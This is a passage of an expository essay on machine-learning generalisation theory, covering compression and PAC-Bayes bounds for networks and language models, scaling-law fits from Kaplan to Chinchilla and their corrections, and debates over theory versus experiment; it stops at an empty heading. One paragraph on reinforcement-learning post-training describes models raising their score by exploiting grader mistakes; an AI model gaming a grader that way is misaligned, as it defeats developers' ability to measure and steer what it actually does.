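Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent to work by physicists in 1989, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites studies from that year through to 2000, so the curve is neither recent nor specific to deep learning. Nor is it a contradiction for test error to fall while an upper bound on it rises. But anyone who used the classical picture to choose a model's size would have stopped at the bottom of the U-shaped error curve, whereas the networks that came to dominate the field were past the peak, at least when Belkin and colleagues wrote.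 Researchers call such networks *overparameterised* because they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly.

### Theorems that pass the random-label test

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson answers that such a measure had been available for decades, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization".

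The measure comes from a small change to the proof for finite classes. That proof gives every model an equal share, δ/|H|, of the permitted chance of failure. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing any data, assign each model h a positive number P(h) so that the numbers add up to at most 1, and give model h a share of P(h)δ. The chances of failure still add up to at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the gap of every model is at most

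√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Theorists call this *non-uniform* learning because each model now has its own bound. The class of models can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. A natural way to choose P(h) is to fix a code for describing models and halve P(h) for every extra bit in the description. A network that compresses to k bits then adds about k × ln 2 inside the square root, however many parameters it has. The 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David already contained the theorem.

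This bound can separate true labels from random ones. Someone who has the training images and a network that fits 50,000 random labels perfectly can read off all the labels. A description of the network must therefore contain, on average, at least as much information as the labels do, which for ten classes is about 166,000 bits. The bound is then at least

√(166,000 × ln 2 / 100,000) ≈ 1.07

or 107 percentage points, which is vacuous, as it ought to be. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, since true labels follow patterns.

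PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester published in 1999, develop the same idea. They cover a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q, and replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far Q is from a distribution P chosen in advance. If the weights can vary a lot without harming the predictions, Q can be broad and the penalty is small. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used a method that Langford and Caruana had applied in 2001 to a network with two hidden units. They adjusted Q to minimise the bound, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. According to Wilson, their bounds were non-vacuous for MNIST with true labels but vacuous with noisy labels.

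Later bounds were tighter. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues showing that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. That is close to the test error of an ordinary network from 2016.

Wilson also reproduces the puzzling behaviour without a neural network. He fits a polynomial with powers up to 150, penalising higher powers more heavily. The polynomial follows simple data smoothly and can still fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, another classical method, fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still has reasonable test accuracy. Both models can represent almost anything but are weighted towards simple solutions when those fit. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*.

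Wilson is right that the theorems existed and that random labels do not invalidate them. But Nagarajan and Kolter also objected that the small bounds of the time applied to compressed or randomised networks, not to the networks originally trained. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. But this is a different classifier, and no uniform convergence bound can be transferred to the original. They suggest that compressing a real network may likewise remove the irregular part. If so, the bound explains why the compressed network works, but not why the original behaves like it. Wilson replies that recent bounds also cover networks trained in the ordinary way, if they compress well afterwards.

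The theorem implies that a network with a low training error and a short description will generalise. Wilson acknowledges that it doesn't explain why training finds such networks. He suggests that compressible solutions take up more of the space of possible weights as networks grow, and cites an experiment in which randomly guessing weights until they fitted the data produced networks that generalised competitively. He calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards simplicity.

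None of these bounds replaces a held-out test, which limits the true error without any compression. The bounds are useful mainly as explanations.

### Bounds for language models

The finite-class formula gave a limit of about 1,500 percentage points for a million-parameter image network. Applied to a large language model, it looks much better. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.12 trillion bits, and the formula gives

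√(1.12 × 10¹² × ln 2 / (2 × 1.4 × 10¹²)) ≈ 0.53

Without any compression, the bound is 53 percentage points. It depends only on the ratio of bits to examples, so it is the same for any 16-bit model with 20 tokens per parameter. The image network had 50,000 examples for a million parameters, or one example for every 20 parameters.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the theorem does not apply. It assumes independent examples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. It also assumes an error between 0 and 1, but the usual loss for a language model is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and this grows without limit as p approaches zero. Even a good model often fails to guess the exact next word, so adding 53 points to its training error would leave only a weak guarantee.

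*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) dealt with both obstacles. It treated whole documents as the examples, since these can be drawn independently. To limit the loss, it mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which gives every token a probability of at least α/V, where α is the weight on guessing and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The loss then varies by at most log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and this range multiplies the square root in the bound. With α at 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the range is about 19 bits, which would turn the 0.53 for Chinchilla into roughly 10 bits per token.

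Counting documents instead of tokens leaves far fewer examples, so the model had to be compressed to an extremely small size. Lotfi and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it from scratch so that all its weights were computed from a much shorter list of numbers, which they then stored at low precision. The resulting bound, 12.12 bits per token, was the first non-vacuous one for a language model. Random guessing scores 15.62, and the bound for the ordinary version of the model was 70.76. But compression made the model much worse. It scored 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, against 4.35 for the ordinary version, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

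Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, went back to counting tokens as examples. Successive tokens are not independent, but the difference between each token's loss and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero. Sums of such differences, known as martingales, obey an inequality much like Hoeffding's. With billions or trillions of examples in the bound's denominator, much milder compression was enough. The researchers could take finished models and round the weights, down to 2 bits each for Meta's LLaMA2 models.

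| Model | Compression | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Trained in compressed form (2023) | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Weights rounded after training (2024) | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight (2024) | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 2 bits per weight (2024) | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight (2024) | 6.39 | 14.97 |

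These models write good text, but the bound means less for them because the 2024 theorem covers only contexts that occur in the sample of text used to compute it. It limits the average loss when the next token is drawn afresh after each of those contexts, and does not cover a passage with a new beginning. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a real test, because many different words can follow most contexts. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, they also estimated the quantity that the theorem bounds, and found that it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. The best bound for a simple statistical model of word sequences that looks back at only a token or two was worse, at 10.5 bits.

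In the table, the largest LLaMA2 model predicts text best but has the weakest bound of the three, because its compressed file is about ten times the size of the smallest model's while the amount of text in the formula is the same for both. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) instead increase the data with model size, in the proportion that Chinchilla made standard. The number of parameters per token then stays constant, so the simple formula would show no improvement. Their inequality also accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. That variation falls as models grow, and so does the reduction in quality from rounding the weights. The bounds therefore tighten with scale, at a rate that Finzi and colleagues summarise in a scaling law for the generalisation gap.

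## Fitted trends: how scaling laws took over prediction

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of its training data or the computing power used to train it. OpenAI used one to make its forecast for GPT-4. The simplest form is a *power law*, L = aX^(−b), where L is the loss, X is any of these quantities, and every tenfold increase in X cuts the loss by the same percentage. On logarithmic axes, the results of small training runs then lie close to a straight line, which developers extend to predict the loss of larger runs.

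### Learning curves in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu applied this method to translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each training set into random samples, each about twice the size of the one before. For every sample, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

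In every field, the error followed a power law once there was enough data. Earlier theory had mostly predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but the measured curves were usually much flatter. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Common theoretical prediction | −0.5 | 4 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times |
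| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 39,000 times |

Part of the difference arises because the theory assumed a fixed class of models, whereas Hestness and colleagues let the models grow with the data. Two translation models of fixed size had exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, closer to the prediction but still short of it.

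Changing the network design moved the curve up or down without changing its slope. Two very different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. The power law did not hold for very small datasets, and with fewer than about 25 images per class, the image networks did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also expected the error to stop falling once datasets were large enough, for example because some labels were wrong, but they had seen this only on toy problems.

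When their largest language models drifted above the line, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the law harder to refute, because only runs that miss the line get more tuning.

### Adding model size and computing power

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers and added model size and computing power to the list of quantities. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and their data sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted one law for each quantity, for cases where the other two were not the bottleneck:

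L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the amount of computation in petaflop-days (about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations each). The loss is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The first formula gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. Extrapolated to ten billion, more than the largest model in the study had, it gives 1.99.

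The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers.

Kaplan and colleagues then concluded that, as a developer's computing budget C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with a hundred times the budget should make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. Developers did build much larger models on roughly constant amounts of data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

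### Dividing a fixed budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice at DeepMind and found it wrong. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide computing between model size and training text. The first took the lowest loss that any run reached for each amount of computing. The second fixed nine amounts of computing, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The third fitted a single formula to all the results. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. A developer with a hundred times as much computing should therefore train a model about ten times larger on about ten times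 as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Developers shrink it gradually over a run, and the loss falls further as the steps become small. A reading taken partway through a long schedule therefore overstates the loss that a shorter run would reach with a schedule matched to its length. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which biased their comparison even though the fitted curves were smooth over many orders of magnitude.

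The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. In the main text of the paper, E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. For Gopher and for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusion, the formula gives:

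| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the predicted loss by 0.031, while the additional text lowers it by 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 means that Chinchilla should give the actual next token a probability about 6% higher, on a geometric average, than the larger model would.

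Training takes about 6ND operations, which comes to 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. The difference does not change which model the formula favours. If Chinchilla were trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, its budget would match Gopher's, and the formula would still predict a loss 0.049 lower.

The same formula gives the best division of any compute budget between model size and training text. With compute fixed, a 1% larger model must be trained on 1% less text. The size penalty then falls by α% and the data penalty rises by β%, so the division is best when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Gopher, these two quantities are 0.018 and 0.070, so it was far too large for its data.

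Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. But Chinchilla also had a better version of the training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales.

### An error in the formula

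Applying the test for the best division to Chinchilla gives 0.028 and 0.046, so by the formula Chinchilla was still too large for its data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed this inconsistency. The formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20, which agreed with the other two methods.

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, did not have DeepMind's data. They reconstructed 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and computing power from the position of its dot and the loss from its colour. They set five outliers aside and refitted the formula to the remaining 240:

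L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two mistakes in the original paper. It had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical data set. The fitting program had also stopped too early because of a badly chosen scale, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The early stop also explained why the paper had reported margins of error so narrow that some 600,000 training runs would have been needed to justify them.

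With the corrected formula, the two quantities for Chinchilla are both 0.028, so its division of the budget was almost exactly right. The practical advice still holds, but the smaller model's predicted advantage over Gopher falls from 0.057 to 0.026.

The published and corrected formulas can also rank two models differently. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.95, better than the 1.99 it predicts for Gopher. The corrected formula predicts 2.02, slightly worse than its prediction of 2.00 for Gopher. Meta released a model of this size, trained on this many tokens, in 2024, but it used different text, so the model's measured loss would not show which formula is right.

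Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer whose model will answer millions of requests may prefer a smaller model trained for longer than the formula recommends, because each answer costs less. Meta therefore had a good reason to use about 286 tokens per parameter for its 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and about 1,875 for its 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.

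### When training loss is already a test

The image networks that Zhang and colleagues studied had zero training error, so all of their true error came from the generalisation gap. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) argues that the reverse is true of language models. Their developers have more text than they can train on, so the gap is close to zero and the training loss includes nearly all of the loss that better training could remove.

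The reason is that each training step computes the model's loss on a batch of text before adjusting the weights. If the text is new, the weights cannot yet depend on it, so the recorded loss is a result on unseen data. The newcomer to the island could do the same by writing down her prediction for each papaya before tasting it. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this when they used training loss, smoothed over many steps, as an unbiased estimate of test loss.

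Xiao shows that training and test curves stay close together while model size grows by a factor of 500 and computing power by a factor of 250,000. Methods for reducing the gap between the curves therefore have little effect. A penalty on large weights raised an image network's test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4%, but it lowered the loss of a 151-million-parameter language model only from 2.980 to 2.975.

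This is a large part of why generalisation bounds lost their practical importance for these models. A developer with a fresh supply of text can measure the loss on new text during training, without extra computation. It is expensive to be wrong about how low the loss will go if the next model costs a hundred times as much, and a bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new text does not predict that.

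The argument no longer holds if the text repeats. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on samples of different sizes. The test loss followed that of a model with unlimited data for a while and then diverged. Hoffmann's formula cannot represent this, because it predicts that a larger model will do better for any fixed amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues used less than one pass through the data in every run and left repeated passes to future work.

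Text can also repeat unintentionally, because the web contains many copies of the same passages. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's much larger training set might have included some of their test text, so they gave less weight to its scores at predicting text.

Post-training by reinforcement learning is a separate exception. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can improve its score by exploiting mistakes in the grader. The developer may also reuse the same tasks many times, so the model can do well on those tasks and badly on new ones. Developers cannot predict either problem from the loss recorded while the model learned to predict text.

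Even when a model trains on each text only once, the "new" text comes from the same source. As the loss of Kaplan and colleagues' models fell on their training source, it fell roughly in parallel on books and Wikipedia, where it stayed higher by a nearly constant amount. That is encouraging for ordinary changes of subject, but nobody had chosen those texts to make the models fail.

### Loss and ability

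People who use a language model care about what it can do, which is only indirectly related to its loss. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, as Hoffmann's formula predicted, but its other results were uneven. Its average MMLU score passed 63.4%, the level forecasters had expected for June 2023, more than a year early. Yet it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 43.6%, against Gopher's 29.5%. The average toxicity of its unprompted text was almost the same, at 0.087 against 0.081 for Gopher. The formula could not have predicted any of these results.

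Some researchers therefore try to predict test scores more directly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built their curves from about 100 models that others had already released, which avoids the cost of training a new series. But model families differ widely, so models from different developers don't naturally fall on one line. And these curves can cover only abilities that already have a test.

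Rare behaviour is even harder to predict, because the loss is an average. If a model has a disastrous loss of 20 nats on one token in a million, those tokens add 0.00002 nats to the average, less than a thousandth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. A developer could forecast the average loss correctly to three decimal places and learn nothing about those tokens.

### How far the curves extend

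Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules. Simon and colleagues likewise list scaling laws with Kepler's and Hooke's laws as simple regularities found by measurement. Physicists eventually explained the gas law by the motion of molecules, which also explained when the law fails. Kaplan and colleagues had no such explanation for their scaling laws, and wrote that without one it is "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Theorists have since derived scaling exponents for simplified models.

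They did predict one point at which their trends would fail. If data grows as slowly as they advised, the loss predicted from computing power eventually falls below what the amount of data allows. They estimated that this would happen at 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla used about 7,000 petaflop-days, but it did not test the prediction because Hoffmann and colleagues had abandoned the slow growth of data that produced the contradiction.

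Trends can also mislead when used to compare methods. Hestness and colleagues suggested trying out new designs on small data sets, because the relative gains seemed likely to persist on larger ones. Xiao gives three examples of curves that cross, so that the better technique in small runs is the worse one in large runs. A developer can afford only one run at the largest sizes, so would not find out that the other technique was better.

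Several works from 2026 examine how scaling laws are fitted. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* re-examines Hoffmann and colleagues' second method. That method fits a parabola, which is symmetric, but under their formula the loss rises equally steeply on both sides of the best model size only if α and β are equal. Otherwise the parabola's lowest point can miss the best size.

The choice of formula also affects predictions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival to Hoffmann's formula that combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's way of coupling size and data. Fitted to one full collection of training runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation. Hoffmann's error was 0.77 within the fitted range and 2.46 far outside it, where the rival's was similar at 2.32. When both were fitted to an L-shaped subset of the runs, the errors far outside the range were 9.82 for Hoffmann's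 formula and 1.57 for the rival. That favours the rival, but a variant of it had an error of 5.87 on the same test.

The most ambitious recent claim of success comes from Marin, an open project. Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026) describes one of a large series of models and cites a report by Held and the project, "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". According to the card, the models have had no safety training, and the recipe is meant to minimise the compute needed to train them, not to run them.

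In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much such a forecast depends on the data and how much on the fitting program. They took four published series of training runs, including one by Held and colleagues, and fitted Hoffmann's formula in the standard way, starting the search from 3,125 points. They then looked for other values of the five constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training run. Estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits, depending on the series.

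The factors are large partly because the curves are so flat. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, a loss 10% lower takes about eight times the computing power, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in computing power. A developer can therefore estimate the loss from a given amount of computing power more accurately than the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

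Some of the spread came from poor searches, which left the standard fits 2% to 180% worse than the best possible. But better searching does not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the optimum that still differed by a factor of 74.6.

A successful forecast at 300 times the fitted range is compatible with this result, because one of many equally good fits may turn out to be right. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast spanned a factor of at least 10,000, but it used three constants instead of five, which leaves less room for ambiguity. Developers are less likely to publish forecasts that missed, so the published successes do not show how often forecasts succeed.

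Mlodozeniec and Frei's remedy is an algorithm that reports the whole range of good fits. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a limit on how well any fit in each box could match the data. It discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit and keeps splitting the rest. This gives a proven range for the loss at any larger size. The range covers every fit within a chosen distance of the best one, as long as the constants lie within the limits set for the search. The proof covers only the fitting and assumes that the formula holds at sizes where nobody has trained a model.

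## Publications, testimony and money: why proof lost its standing

By the early 2020s, a developer planning a large language model relied on fitted curves and test scores, and rarely on theorems. There are four main explanations: the theorems failed, scaling up models gave better results, shared benchmarks (public data sets with an agreed score) settled disputes faster than proofs, and the cost of computing moved research into companies. All four are claims about a community, so the evidence is what its members published and said about their field.

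### How much theory researchers publish

Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year count of papers containing theorems at NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences as empirical or theoretical. The theoretical share was 10% in 2014, peaked at 15% in 2015 and then fell steadily to 6% in 2024.

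The number of theoretical papers still grew about sixfold, from roughly 120 in 2014 to roughly 720 in 2024. These estimates come from applying the percentages to the total number of papers published by the five conferences, which grew about tenfold, from 1,206 to 12,026.

The sorting seems fairly reliable. Authors described 9% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019 as mainly theoretical, and the language model classified 10.3% of that year's accepted papers the same way. But each paper could receive only one of two labels, so a paper that proves a bound and then tests it on real networks may count as empirical. The count also leaves out journals and the specialist Conference on Learning Theory, and starts too late to cover the years when support vector machines were popular.

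Authors also changed how they described their work. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) tracked the wording of papers at machine learning venues. By 2024, language about scale was at about 3.0 times its 2015 level, and language about novelty was at about 2.2 times. Language about rigour rose less. Authors may have used rigour to mean careful experiments, as two prominent critics of the field did in 2017.

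### Breiman's complaint about theorems

In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (Breiman, 1995), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described a "growing emphasis on mathematical theory" in the papers he was sent, and wrote that machine learning would be better off with far fewer theorems. He also asked why large neural networks do not overfit, 21 years before Zhang and colleagues trained such networks on random labels. If Breiman was right about the trend, theorems were still becoming more common at NIPS in the mid-1990s, so proof was not a long-established tradition when it later declined.

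His career gave him reasons to prefer prediction. He began as a probability theorist, then spent thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, but failed because the model produced too many false alarms. In another, he built a decision tree that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a chemical compound contained chlorine. He helped to develop decision trees as a general method and later promoted random forests, which predicted well but were hard to interpret.

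*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes that a particular kind of formula generated the data, estimates its constants and checks the fit. The other treats the source of the data as unknown and judges a method by its accuracy on test data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, but he cited no survey. The statistician David Cox replied that Breiman's critique of mainstream statistics was "based in part on a caricature".

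Breiman's 2001 paper criticised reliance on an assumed formula, not learning theory. He credited theory with "a major advance" because Vapnik's bounds had led to support vector machines. On a standard set of handwritten ZIP code digits, he reported test errors of 6.2% for his own random forest, 5.1% for a neural network tailored to the data and 4.1% for a support vector machine.

Breiman also quoted one of Vapnik's theorems, which gives a much more useful number than a count of parameters when a support vector machine separates the two classes perfectly. The support vectors are the training examples closest to the boundary, and they alone determine its position. With N training examples, the expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by N − 1. If training sets of 1,001 examples have 50 support vectors on average, the bound is 5%, even if the machine uses tens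 of thousands of measurements. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand it, which leaves room for theorems, but only at the later stage.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS for a paper that he and Benjamin Recht had published ten years earlier. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes him as saying "machine learning has become alchemy". He meant that its methods worked but researchers did not understand why.

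Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called this insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also said the demand for guarantees had led the field to "abandon neural nets for over 10 years". In his account, nobody could prove that training a neural network would converge, so researchers moved to convex methods, for which they could prove convergence. LeCun was not against theory, and he was organising a workshop to interest mathematicians in deep learning. But he had a personal stake in this history, because researchers had abandoned his own methods. He listed random features, the subject of Rahimi and Recht's prize-winning paper, among the methods that had displaced them.

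Breiman wrote in 2001 that support vector machines had proved more accurate than neural networks, and his digit results were consistent with this. Researchers who switched to support vector machines therefore had test results as well as theorems to justify the change. LeCun may still be right that they switched because of the proofs, but his claim rests on his recollection.

The steam engine is also a convenient example. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's blog post about the dispute, compared alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon, and later Diffie and Hellman, gave the subject its modern foundations.

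Rahimi and Recht also had a stake, which one might expect to have made them want more proofs. In the abstract of his talk *Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi had promoted an earlier method as having "provably good performance guarantees". Recht had helped to prove the stability bounds for gradient descent, and then to run the random-label experiments that exposed the bounds' limits.

Rahimi and Recht mostly asked for better experiments. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), written a few days after the talk, they wrote that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, and complained that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was teaching, because newcomers saw only whole systems and needed simple experiments and simple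 theorems to learn from.

The addendum also corrected one of the talk's examples of unstable training, which turned out to be caused by a software bug. A change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero.

But it made a stronger point about why theory was difficult. Developers adjust a network's design until the usual training methods can fit it. An optimiser that reduces training error faster can then produce higher test error on the same network. If so, a theorem about the training method alone cannot explain why the network generalises, because developers chose the network to suit the method.

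### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The essay is a common reference for the view that scale wins. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton described the same pattern in speech recognition, in computer vision, and in Go, where it came about twenty years after chess and programs also learned by playing themselves.

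Sutton's essay bears on learning theory only indirectly. It does not mention theorems or proofs. It argues that methods relying on built-in knowledge, such as rules about chess positions or the sounds of words, are eventually outperformed, and a support vector machine has little such knowledge. But if more computing power keeps changing which methods work best, theorists may finish analysing a method after practitioners have moved on.

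Sutton chose the cases he uses as evidence, and the methods that succeed in them, search and learning, are those of his own field. The vision example is also less clear-cut than the others. He acknowledged that modern networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which are assumptions people built in because they suit images.

### What the field rewarded

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure what machine learning researchers value. They labelled the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences from 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, according to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Performance was the most common value, followed by building on earlier work. Performance appeared in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites the 2021 version of the study.

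Two people labelled 40% of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for a task that takes so much judgement. The 87% combines papers from both decades, so it does not show that performance became more important. A paper that values performance can also prove a theorem.

Other critics complained about the quality of both the mathematics and the experiments. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) objected to mathematics that impresses readers without making the argument clearer, and to speculation presented as explanation. Their article in ACM Queue gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors suggested why it worked, and a later paper repeated the suggestion as well known, although some research indicated that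 it might be wrong. Steinhardt also criticised claims from two of his own papers.

In 2018, Sculley and colleagues criticised weak experiments and called for a more scientific understanding of methods. By then, critics inside the field distrusted much of its measurement as well as much of its proof, which makes it harder to say that the field simply replaced proof with sound measurement.

The mathematics in empirical papers may still have been useful. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) examined how long it took to reproduce published results. Papers with more proofs took less time to reproduce, up to about one proof for every two pages. Perhaps proofs force authors to define their methods precisely, or perhaps careful authors write more proofs. The data did not include purely theoretical papers.

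### Did the theorems fail?

The failure of the classical bounds on large networks is well documented, and it explains why practitioners had no theoretical substitute for a held-out test. It explains the fall in theory's share of papers less well, because that share peaked in 2015, before the random-label experiments appeared in late 2016.

The number of theoretical papers continued to grow after the bounds failed. The failure gave theorists a new question, which was why large networks do not overfit. A *Technical Perspective* in Communications of the ACM says that this question "has come to animate the theory of deep learning".

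### Did scale pay better?

The scaling experiments and Sutton's cases provide good evidence that scale improved results. The publication counts are consistent with this. The five conferences published about 10,200 more empirical papers in 2024 than in 2014, but only about 600 more theoretical ones. Theory's share fell mainly because so many people joined the field to do empirical work.

The counts don't show why newcomers came. Some may have wanted to work on larger models, though most newcomers would never have trained one as large as Gopher or Chinchilla. Experiments had also become easier to start. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with public code rose from 13% to 69% over the same period, so a newcomer could often begin by modifying somebody else's program.

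### Did benchmarks settle disputes faster?

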